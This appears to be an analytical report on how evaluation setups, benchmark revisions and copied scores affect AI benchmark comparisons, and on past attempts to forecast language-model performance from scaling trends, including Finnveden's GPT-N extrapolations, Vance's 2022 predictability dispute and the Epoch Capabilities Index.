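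Other parts of the setup have effects of similar size. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, the predecessor of Tau2-Bench, between two ways of connecting to its model. On BrowseComp, a test of persistent web research, Chang and colleagues let their model keep notes in a scratchpad and clear the rest of its working memory. Turning this off lowered the score by 10.7 points. Other developers clear the whole memory when it fills up and start again from the original question, which Chang and colleagues regard as a series of fresh attempts. So a BrowseComp score depends partly on how many attempts the memory policy allows.

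Evaluators sometimes run only part of a benchmark. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. A model that solves 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

Scores from different papers are easiest to compare when a benchmark has a fixed set of questions, needs no tools and has short answers that a simple program can check. GPQA Diamond fits this description, as does AIME if evaluators average over many runs. Scores are hard to compare when they also depend on an agent's software, a simulated user or a judge model.

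MATH-500 is an exception to this pattern, because it has short answers and needs no tools, yet two of GPT-5's scores on it are 14 points apart. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores are an older exception. Epoch AI says that the prompt has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests, but that this was not always so. Trends that go back to 2020 or 2023 may therefore have more setup noise at their early end, where there are also fewer models to average it out.

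An open model's score can depend on which company hosts it, even on GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's tests, one host did not receive the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who used only that host might have concluded that longer reasoning does not help.

### Two larger breaks

The widest recent gap between two official scores is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive environments. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, published both scores. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

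Readers would think the test has plenty of room for progress if they saw only the lower score, and almost none if they saw only the higher one. On the logit scale, where forecasters usually fit their lines, the scores are about 0.5 and 6.9. That gap of 6.4 is larger than the gap between 50% and 98%, which is about 4. A forecaster who compared an earlier model's Standard score with Astra's 99.9% would count the whole 6.4 as progress between models.

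Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one for like-for-like comparison. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for agent benchmarks in general, saying that a standardised harness is usually enough to compare models, but that measuring the best current systems can do requires the leading products. It also warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning it to the test. A trend needs scores from one kind of harness throughout. If this excludes the highest published score, the trend will show how models perform under a common harness and understate what a customer could achieve with the best software.

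A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50.

Such a correction can raise a strong model's score by many more points than a weak model's. Suppose that a model never gets credit for a faulty problem and that faulty problems are otherwise no harder than sound ones. With 42% of the problems faulty, dividing an old score by 0.58 gives its equivalent on a sound test, so 5% becomes about 9% and 50% becomes about 86%. A series that switches from the old version to the new one will therefore show a jump whose size depends on when the switch occurs. The real effect will differ from this example because models can match a wrong answer key by accident and Epoch AI corrected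 some tiers more than others.

Smaller revisions are common. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, fixes 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some of the 28 had time or memory limits that were too tight. LiveCodeBench regularly adds new programming problems, so its scores are comparable only if they cover problems from the same months. Mistral reported 63.6% for its Mistral-Small-4 without saying which months it used. Chang and colleagues rejected that figure and instead used a score of 57.9% from another company, Zyphra, which had stated a matching period.

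### Where comparison tables get their numbers

A release report usually compares a new model with its rivals, but developers often take the rivals' scores from other reports, so readers may be wrong to assume that all the models were tested under the same conditions. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 of the 64 reports linked from the documentation of a popular software library for open models. In 22 of the 40, the developers had taken some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. In 8, they had rerun every model under one setup. Only 8 of the 40 included any evaluation by a third party.

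Two language models from different companies coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed about copying in 82% of the reports and about rerunning in 85%. A program checked that each quotation they gave as evidence appeared in the report, but no person checked whether the models had interpreted it correctly, so the counts could be off by a few reports. The sample contains only open models, so the counts don't cover closed ones.

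Model papers sometimes have to copy a score from an earlier report, for example when a rival's model is no longer available. The difference between two models in a table may then come from their evaluation setups, and a score that appears in five reports may come from a single run. Counting those five as independent confirmations would make the score look much more certain than it is.

The source table in Chang and colleagues' report shows how many sources such a comparison can mix. They prefer a developer's own figures, fill gaps from other reports or leaderboards, and let the benchmark owner's leaderboard override both. Under these rules, the 14 scores they list for GPT-OSS-120B come from six sources. OpenAI's own report supplied three, the developers of Qwen3.5 supplied five, and the report on Solar Open, another rival, supplied three. NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis and the owner of Multi-challenge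 supplied one each. Chang and colleagues say the copied columns are reference points, not a comparison under a common setup. Most release reports have no appendix listing where each score came from.

Rerunning every model in a common setup solves this problem, but the setup can favour the model of the company that chose it. Amazon ran four of the ten models in its table itself, and for most agent benchmarks it used the harness in which it had trained Rufus-Air but not the other three. On SWE-bench Verified, Rufus-Air scored 65.6% and Nemotron-3-Super 59.2%, and some of that lead may come from Rufus-Air's training in the harness.

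Analysts who pool scores from many reports inherit these problems. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) rates models for banking work using only scores reported by others, covering 288 models and 452 benchmarks. Hudson treats each benchmark as a series of matches in which the model with the higher score wins, and gives more weight to benchmarks that still separate the leading models. This avoids averaging percentages from tests of different difficulty. But a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 20, so Qwen3.5 would beat GPT-OSS-120B or lose to it depending on whether he used Red Hat's or NVIDIA's AIME score. His data come from LLM Stats, the site that lists GPT-5 at 84.7% on MATH-500.

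Researchers met the same difficulty in pruning, an older part of machine learning. Pruning means removing parts of a neural network so that it is smaller and needs less computation, ideally with little loss of accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) pooled the results of 81 papers and pruned hundreds of models under controlled conditions. The papers shared so few benchmarks and metrics that the researchers could hardly compare the methods or tell how much progress the field had made in three decades. In response, they published software for standardised tests. Three years later, in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) still found the field unclear. They pointed to disagreement about what counts as a fair comparison and to papers that had used badly chosen training settings.

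## Extrapolating the GPT-3 paper's results, 2020 to 2023

A forecaster can avoid most mismatches between sources by taking every score from one paper that tested several models in the same way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3 with seven smaller models of the same design, and its appendix lists the scores of all eight. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated those scores to larger models in a forum post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). He added newer models in 2022 and 2023, in two posts that are now part of a series under the same title. With each update, he had to guess more about the models he added.

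### From eight models to a trend

The eight models have between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Brown and colleagues tested each model with no worked examples in the prompt, with one ("one-shot"), and with typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). Finnveden used the few-shot scores and kept the paper's 11 task categories, such as translation and reading comprehension.

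Guessing earns 50% on some tests and nothing on others, so he first put all scores on a common scale between chance and an assumed maximum:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{max}} - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

In HellaSwag, for example, a model chooses which of four endings best continues a description, so chance accuracy is 25%. The appendix of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives 33.5% for the smallest model and 79.3% for GPT-3. If the maximum is 100%, the smallest model's score is (33.5 − 25)/75 = 11% of the way from chance to the maximum, and GPT-3's is (79.3 − 25)/75 = 72%.

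Finnveden set the maximum scores by judgement. Where a human score existed, he assumed a maximum about 5% above it. For translation he found no good data and guessed 55 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation. GPT-3's German-to-English score of 40.6 is 74% of that maximum. If he had guessed 45, the same score would be 90% of the maximum, and the task would look almost finished.

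He then averaged the categories, giving each the same weight. If he had averaged the individual benchmarks, arithmetic would have dominated, because it has 10 benchmarks and a typical category has about 4.5. GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic would then have made the whole trend appear to accelerate. Brown and colleagues had published an average over 42 benchmarks, but warned readers not to treat it as rigorous.

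Finnveden plotted scores against loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. He assumed that two models with the same loss would do about equally well on the benchmarks, however they had reached it. He didn't plot scores against model size because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. This was far more text than the small models needed, so they performed unusually well for their size, and a line fitted to model size would be too flat.

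To turn future losses into future budgets he needed a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that gives the loss from a model's size and its training data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published two in 2020, and the two contradict each other for models above roughly a trillion parameters. One of them then promises a loss for less compute than it would take to read the necessary data even once. Finnveden used the other. Under that law, with N parameters and D tokens,

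$$D \propto N^{0.74}, \qquad C \approx 6ND \propto N^{1.74}$$

where C is the training compute. A model ten times larger needs about 5.5 times the data and 55 times the compute. An alternative set of constants from the same paper would have raised his compute estimates by a factor of 2 to 5.

Another forum post on the same appendix, *Predictions for GPT-N*, used a simpler method, plotting scores against model size and judging many of the trends by eye. It concluded that about half of the tested skills, including HellaSwag, would probably not improve much with larger models. GPT-3's error rate on HellaSwag was 20.7%, and GPT-4's was 4.7%. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in more than size, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the forecast was too pessimistic, as Finnveden's argument about model size predicts.

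### Straight lines, sigmoids and three exceptions

Finnveden expected progress on each benchmark to follow some S-shaped curve. But with noisy data, an analyst can't tell where such a curve will bend until there are many points beyond the bend, and he had few. He therefore fitted two simple shapes, a straight line and a sigmoid, which is an S-curve. He fixed the sigmoid to run from 0% to 100% with its steepest point at 50%. He thought the straight lines would reach scores above 90% too early. He preferred the sigmoid as a middle guess but thought it more likely to be too low than too high, because the data still looked straight and the sigmoid would soon begin to flatten, though he called this speculation.

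Scores rose at similar rates in most categories, but not in arithmetic, word scrambling or ANLI. On two-digit addition, the six smallest models scored between 2% and 12%, the next largest scored 55.5%, and GPT-3 scored 100%. On the scrambling task of removing symbols inserted into a word, the three largest models scored 11%, 27% and 67%. In ANLI, models judge whether a statement is consistent with a passage, and its makers collected questions that had fooled earlier models. On its third round, the seven smaller models scored within three points of the 33% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 40.2%.

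A trend through the smaller models would not have predicted any of these jumps. Finnveden thought that arithmetic and scrambling were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick, and that averages over many tasks should be steadier. He didn't draw straight lines for the three exceptions or a sigmoid for ANLI, but he kept all three in the average.

He concluded that near-maximum scores across the benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times more compute, at a cost of about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times more had been enough, and thought success more likely than not with 100,000 to 1 million times more. These estimates left out improvements in algorithms and hardware, which he expected to cut the cost considerably.

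### PaLM and PaLM 2

The first test came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden compared its scores with the sigmoids he had fitted to the GPT-3 data alone. PaLM's average score was on trend. It scored above the curve for SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, matched the curves for common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and fell below those for question answering, sentence completion and pronoun puzzles.

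Google had not reported PaLM's loss on GPT-3's test text, so Finnveden calculated it from the model's size and data. The GPT-3 points used measured losses, and GPT-3 had done slightly worse than the scaling law predicts. If PaLM also did worse, its real loss was higher than he assumed, and it scored better for its loss than the graph shows. On the other hand, two years of better training methods should have lifted PaLM above a curve based on 2020 models, so Finnveden thought its "on trend" result looked more like a shortfall.

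PaLM 2 followed in May 2023, and Google's report gave one-shot scores instead of few-shot ones, which can be very different. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scores 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with several. Finnveden therefore had to redraw his graph with one-shot scores for every model.

Google did not publish PaLM 2's size either. According to a leak to the press, it had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. Finnveden considered anything from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ possible. PaLM 2's average was slightly above the trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end, so the comparison could not have revealed a modest error in the forecast.

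### A new scaling law moves the forecast

Between the first two posts and the third, Finnveden also replaced the scaling law. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla, and their equation became known as the Chinchilla law. It splits the loss into a fixed part, which reflects how unpredictable text is, and a reducible part:

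$$L_{\text{reducible}} = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Under this law, parameters and data should grow at the same rate, and a given amount of compute gives a lower loss than under Kaplan's. Every curve on the graph therefore reached a given score with less compute, which moved the forecast closer before Finnveden had added any new scores.

The switch was also awkward because losses from the two papers are not comparable. The researchers measured them on different texts and with different tokens. For each GPT-3 model, Finnveden took the reported loss, used Kaplan's law to find the combination of model size and data that would reach it with the least compute, and entered that combination into the Chinchilla equation. Entering the models' actual sizes and data instead would have changed the estimated compute by a factor of about 4 for the smallest model and 1.6 for GPT-3.

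The constants in the equation were wrong as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from a published chart, reading the compute and model size from each point's position and the loss from its colour. The published equation fitted these runs poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents in print, and their fitting software had stopped before it found the best values. Besiroglu and colleagues give the corrected equation as

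$$L_{\text{reducible}} = \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Finnveden had used the rounded version, under which PaLM is as good as an ideally proportioned model trained with 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The corrected version raises that figure to 1.5 × 10²⁴. This moves PaLM by about a factor of two along the compute axis, although its scores haven't changed.

Hoffmann and colleagues had also claimed far too much precision. Their interval for the exponent relating optimal model size to compute was about 0.001 wide. An interval that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs, and they probably had 400 to 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the chart again and found an interval more than forty times wider, but still supported the advice to scale model size and data together.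 Researchers still commonly use the same fitting procedure, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the procedure's choice of starting values "entirely heuristic".

### GPT-4 on four benchmarks

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the model's size, training data or compute, citing competition and safety. Finnveden therefore used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 60 times GPT-3's compute, and assumed that OpenAI had used this compute as efficiently as the Chinchilla scaling law allows. The report also covered only 4 of the more than 20 benchmarks in his earlier graphs. The table shows the scores in percent, with the number of worked examples in brackets. The normalised columns assume a maximum of 100% for every test, but Finnveden may have used different maximums.

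| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3, normalised | GPT-4, normalised | GPT-4 against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 79.3 (20) | 95.3 (10) | 72 | 94 | on it |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.5 (50) | 96.3 (25) | 35 | 95 | above |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 77.7 (50) | 87.5 (5) | 55 | 75 | below |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.5 (20) | 80.9 (3) | 37 | 81 | below |

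The average score rose from 50% to 86% on the table's scale, which put GPT-4 on the trend. The result is also consistent with Finnveden's view in 2020, when he doubted that a hundredfold increase in compute would bring near-maximum scores on every benchmark.

This is weak support for the method, because one forecast was too low and two were too high, and these errors partly cancelled in the average. If the errors on four benchmarks are independent and typically 10 points each, their average is typically off by only 5. The curves had also changed since 2020, because Finnveden had added PaLM's scores to the fit and changed the scaling law.

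Forecasts are easier to get right when scores are already high. On a sigmoid drawn through the GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores for HellaSwag, doubling GPT-4's compute would raise the expected score by only about 1 point, so an accurate forecast there is only weak evidence that the compute estimate or the slope was right. The same doubling would add almost 5 points on DROP, which had more room left, and the forecast missed on that benchmark.

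OpenAI also gave GPT-4 fewer worked examples than GPT-3. It gave half as many on HellaSwag and ARC, but a tenth as many on WinoGrande and about a seventh on DROP, the two tests where GPT-4 fell short. GPT-3 scored 4.5 points lower on WinoGrande with one example than with 50, so part of GPT-4's shortfall there may come from having fewer examples. With only four benchmarks, the link between fewer examples and the shortfalls could easily be a coincidence.

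Finnveden had expected GPT-4 to beat the trend because of better algorithms and fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so he judged the result perhaps slightly low. But OpenAI ran these benchmarks on the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was not a reason to expect higher scores. Readers could also draw quite different forecasts from his graphs. One commenter took the GPT-4 graph to mean that reaching 95% performance would take less than 100 times as much compute. A reply recommended the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM, which covers more benchmarks, and put the figure at about 1,000 times.

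OpenAI's own forecasts of GPT-4 had none of these gaps in the data. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, knew the compute of each, and predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Before training ended, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only where small models sometimes succeed.

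### Do sigmoids extrapolate badly?

A commenter on the 2023 post objected to the sigmoids themselves and recommended the curve proposed by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. When both axes are logarithmic, a simple power law is a straight line. A broken scaling law is a chain of straight segments with smooth bends between them. With a single bend, its equation can be written as

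$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c}\,\bigl[1+(x/d)^{1/f}\bigr]^{g f}}$$

Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, x is the quantity being scaled, and a is the limit that y approaches. The constants b and c set the height and slope of the first segment. The bend has a position d, a change of slope g and a sharpness f. Each further bend adds a square bracket to the denominator, with its own three constants. Unlike a sigmoid, the curve can leave chance level quickly and approach the maximum slowly, or leave slowly and approach quickly.

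Caballero and colleagues compared this curve with four older ones on 20 language tasks, fitting each to results from smaller training sets and predicting the results for larger ones. Their curve was the most accurate on 75% of the tasks. One of the older curves, which becomes Finnveden's sigmoid if one of its constants is set to 1, was the most accurate on none. They also fitted their curve to data from the same GPT-3 appendix and report accurate predictions for models more than ten times larger than those in the fit.

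Finnveden took the objection to mean that how fast models rise above chance level is not a guide to how fast they will approach the maximum, and he found this plausible. But he replied that his data points were much too noisy to extend a line from the last few. As a practical compromise, he suggested fitting a separate power law to the scores above about 50%.

His data would barely have supported even the compromise. Of the eight GPT-3 models, four score above 50% on HellaSwag after normalisation, one does on WinoGrande, and none do on ARC or DROP. A broken law with a single bend has six constants to estimate from those eight models, while his sigmoid has two. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot will see next, fitted such a law to 47 measurements.

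The broken law also can't predict a bend that lies beyond the data. On four-digit addition, Caballero and colleagues found a sharp bend at about 415 training examples, but could extrapolate accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. On GPT-3's arithmetic tasks, most of the rise came in the last one or two of the eight models, so a forecaster with results from only the six smallest would have seen no sign of it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that single best-fit curves, including broken laws, omit this kind of uncertainty, and proposes a method that predicts a range of possible continuations.

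## Does past improvement on a task predict the next? The 2022 dispute

Finnveden expected averages over many tasks to be steadier than single tasks. In May 2022, a month after Google published PaLM's results, Alyssa Vance asked on the forum LessWrong whether single tasks follow any trend. Her post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, concluded that a task's recent improvement has "exactly zero predictive power" for its next improvement. Many readers disagreed, and their objections apply whenever someone forecasts a single benchmark from a few published scores.

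### Correlating one gain with the next

Vance copied task scores from DeepMind's papers on Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's paper on PaLM. Many of the tasks came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that researchers contributed. For each task, Vance took three models of increasing size and calculated the gain from the small model to the middle one and from the middle one to the large one. If some tasks steadily improve faster than others, the two gains should be correlated across tasks. Vance reported the square of this correlation, R², which is the share of the variation in the later gains that a straight-line prediction from the earlier gains explains.

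For Gopher, the later gain was from the 7-billion-parameter model to the full 280-billion-parameter model. Its correlation with the earlier gain was about zero on BIG-bench tasks and on MMLU subjects. Vance also found a correlation of about zero between the gain up to Gopher and the gain from Gopher to Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text. For PaLM, which came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the BIG-bench scores gave an R² of 0.04, or a correlation of about 0.2.

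Vance had expected easy tasks to improve quickly at every step, which would make the correlation positive. Noise would make it negative, because an unluckily low score for the middle model reduces the gain before it and increases the gain after it. The two effects could cancel, but Vance thought they were unlikely to do so every time. Vance instead compared task performance to a stock index, which rises over the years although nobody can predict its individual movements.

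### What the readers objected to

Several readers thought the scores were too noisy. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, while the largest has 1,534. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error is 5 points on 100 questions and 1.3 points on 1,534. Training adds more noise, since a second model trained in the same way would score somewhat differently. Hoffmann and colleagues say in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once, so nobody could measure this variation for it.

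Others pointed out that the smaller Gopher models were mostly guessing. A clear example from the Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), is RACE-h, a set of reading questions from high-school exams with four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25%. Models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, and Gopher scored 71.6%. The differences between the three small models are almost no help in predicting the 41-point rise from the largest of them to Gopher.

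One reader argued that S-shaped progress could produce a zero correlation even without noise. The earlier gain helps predict the later one only if the middle model is on the steep part of the curve. Gopher is 39 times the size of the next-largest model in its family, so performance on a task could rise from guessing to its plateau within that one step. The earlier gain would then do little to help predict the later one if nobody could say in advance where the task's steep part begins.

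The essayist Gwern objected to using percentages instead of logits. Vance repeated the Gopher analysis on the logit scale and still found no correlation. For MMLU, Vance first subtracted 14 points, the lowest score of any model on any subject, to reduce the effect of guessing, but the result didn't change. Few of the scores were above 90%, so the 100% ceiling was probably not the problem. Changing the scale can't help if the small models' scores contain no information about the next improvement.

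Gwern also objected to counting each task as a separate observation. The scores on the 62 BIG-bench tasks in the Gopher comparison all came from the same few models. If something in one model's training helped it with a whole group of tasks, its scores on those tasks would rise together. Splitting the tasks into single questions would add thousands of data points but no new models. Vance replied that tasks are natural units because questions within a task are much more alike than questions from different tasks. That is a good reason to compare tasks, but it doesn't answer Gwern's objection. A correlation across 62 tasks describes one sequence of models, and only more sequences can show whether the pattern is general. Vance's Gopher and Chinchilla comparisons also share many scores, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

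### Would noise make the correlation negative?

Vance's main reply was that very noisy scores should produce a negative correlation, not zero. A correlation of exactly zero was unusual in Vance's simulation with 60 tasks. One reader answered that a correlation near zero means there is just enough signal to offset the noise.

A short derivation shows when this happens. Let g be how fast a task improves, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors in the three models' scores on it. The errors are independent of each other and of g, and they have the same variance. The numbers a and b say how much real improvement each step brings. The two gains are

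$$\Delta_1 = a\,g + e_2 - e_1, \qquad \Delta_2 = b\,g + e_3 - e_2$$

Only g and e₂ appear in both gains, and e₂ has opposite signs in them. The covariance is therefore

$$\text{Cov}(\Delta_1,\Delta_2) = ab\,\text{Var}(g) - \text{Var}(e)$$

Real differences between tasks push the covariance up, and the shared middle score pulls it down. If the steps are equal (a = b = 1), dividing by the variance of the gains gives the correlation:

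$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(g) - \text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(g) + 2\,\text{Var}(e)}$$

The table shows the result when the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, as on a test with 100 questions.

| Standard deviation of g, in points | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When both standard deviations are 5 points, both variances are 25 and the correlation is zero, even though some tasks do improve faster than others. A forecaster who knew each task's g could explain a third of the variance in the next gain (25 out of 75). The earlier gain has no predictive value here only because the middle model's error cancels g's contribution to the correlation.

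Approximate cancellation is enough to keep R² low. R² is below 0.04 for any standard deviation of g between about 3.6 and 6.6 points. With 60 independent tasks, chance can also move a measured correlation by about 0.25 in either direction, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a standard deviation of g from about 3 to 7 points.

Models that answer the same questions share the error that comes from the choice of questions, and this shared error cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, Var(e) in both formulas becomes (1 − ρ)Var(e). In the example where both standard deviations are 5 points, a ρ of 0.5 would raise the correlation between successive gains from zero to 0.25. The usual standard error therefore overstates the noise in a gain, and real differences between tasks are easier to detect than you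 would expect from that standard error.

Vance's reply also fails when the steps are very unequal. Suppose the small and middle models are both guessing, so that a = 0 and the earlier gain is only noise. The covariance is then negative, but the correlation can still be close to zero if the real improvement in the later step varies a lot. One reader made this point about the step to Gopher, where capability increased by much more than the noise.

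The Gopher paper's scores support this. For the 27 MMLU subjects from astronomy to high-school psychology in its alphabetical table, the correlations between gains are as follows.

| Earlier gain | Later gain | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 417 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 1.4 billion to 7.1 billion | −0.57 |
| 1.4 billion to 7.1 billion | 7.1 billion to 280 billion | 0.10 |
| 417 million to 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion to 280 billion | 0.07 |

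Among the three small models, the correlation is close to the −0.5 that pure noise would produce. Gains between these models have a standard deviation of about 6 points, as would gains between two models guessing on 100 questions. Vance's post also reports a similar negative correlation, after a reader named Tamay suggested predicting the 7-billion model from the 1-billion one.

The gains from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters have a standard deviation of 14.8 points. If the small models had been guessing on 100 questions per subject, the formula would give an expected correlation of −0.2 in the second row, or an R² of 0.04. With 27 subjects, chance could easily raise that R² to 0.10. The two gains in the last row have no score in common, so nothing pulls their correlation down, yet it is still near zero. For MMLU, the most likely explanation is therefore that the small models had not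 yet begun to improve, rather than that signal and noise happened to cancel.

Cancellation is more plausible for PaLM, whose models scored further above chance and differed in size by factors of 8 to 9. One reader thought PaLM's gains were positively correlated, especially on the logit scale.

The data support a narrower claim than the post's title. A linear prediction based only on each task's last improvement could not have identified which tasks would improve most at the next step. Progress was still predictable in other ways. Gopher beat the best of the smaller models in its family on all but 16 of 152 tasks, so predicting improvement on every task would have been right about 90% of the time. The average trend that Finnveden had drawn from the GPT-3 paper also fit PaLM's results reasonably well.

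With four or more model sizes, a forecaster can avoid the shared error by comparing gains that have no model in common, as in the last row. In the example where both standard deviations are 5 points, this would raise the expected correlation from zero to 0.33.

### Filling in a table and forecasting a larger model

A year later, another analysis of BIG-bench seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 published results for 51 models from six families, including GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, on 313 tasks. They trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they hid a random tenth of the results, the network predicted them with a typical error of 5 points and an R² of 0.95.

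This R² is not comparable with Vance's, because Ye and colleagues predicted scores and Vance predicted gains. Scores differ widely between tasks, so a method can raise its R² by capturing which tasks are hard. An error of 5 points and an R² of 0.95 imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 22 points. A formula that used only each model's average and each task's average reached an R² of 0.71. A method can therefore predict scores well without predicting which tasks will gain most from a larger model.

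The random split also made the problem easier. If a model's score with two worked examples is hidden, its scores on the same task with one and three examples may be in the training data. Even tasks known for sudden jumps were predictable in this setting, with an R² of 0.94. Ye and colleagues suggest that this was because the training data included the jump in other models or with other numbers of examples. When they hid all results for certain combinations of model families and tasks, R² fell to 0.86.

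They tested real extrapolation only in an appendix, by hiding all results at the top end of the range.

| Hidden results | Typical error, in points | R² |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| All with three worked examples | 6.2 | 0.93 |
| The largest GPT-3 | 13.1 | 0.70 |
| The largest PaLM | 27.1 | 0.15 |

An R² of zero means doing no better than predicting the model's own average score for every task, so the forecast for PaLM was close to useless. When forecasting GPT-3, the network could learn from other companies' models of similar or greater size, but it had no such data for PaLM, whose largest version was the largest model in the collection. When Ye and colleagues added a tenth of PaLM's results to the training data, R² rose to 0.68.

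Filling a gap among known results is easier than forecasting a larger model's score, because the forecast has known results on only one side and many different curves fit them equally well. A low error on randomly hidden scores is therefore poor evidence that a method can forecast, and a back-test has to hide the newest or largest models completely. PaLM may still have been predictable, because a simple curve or even the previous model's score may give a better forecast than a flexible neural network.

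Later studies also found that tasks differ in how predictable they are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed data on how task performance changes with a model's loss. After a transformation, performance closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even where those capabilities are hard to predict. This supports Finnveden's assumption that loss is a good common scale for different models, but it doesn't show what score a lower loss will bring.

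More data on each model can make individual tasks easier to forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the scores of models saved at many points during training and on their losses on individual tokens. The network predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. Release reports rarely include these intermediate scores, so a forecaster who relies on the reports usually has only a few points per task, as Vance did.

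## Joining many benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark gives a forecaster few useful points, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about how capable a model is. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to build a longer series by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes their method, which gives each model one capability score. Epoch AI publishes regularly updated scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, paid for the paper. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch AI has full rights.

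### How shared models link the benchmarks

The method uses the S-shaped curve from the start of this report, now with a label for each model m and each benchmark b:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

As before, C is capability, D is difficulty and α is the slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability takes a model from a low score to a high one. The equation contains no dates and no training compute, so it does not require capability scores to rise steadily over time.

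Models tested on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks to each other. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and only one of three models was tested on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | no score |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | no score | 73% |

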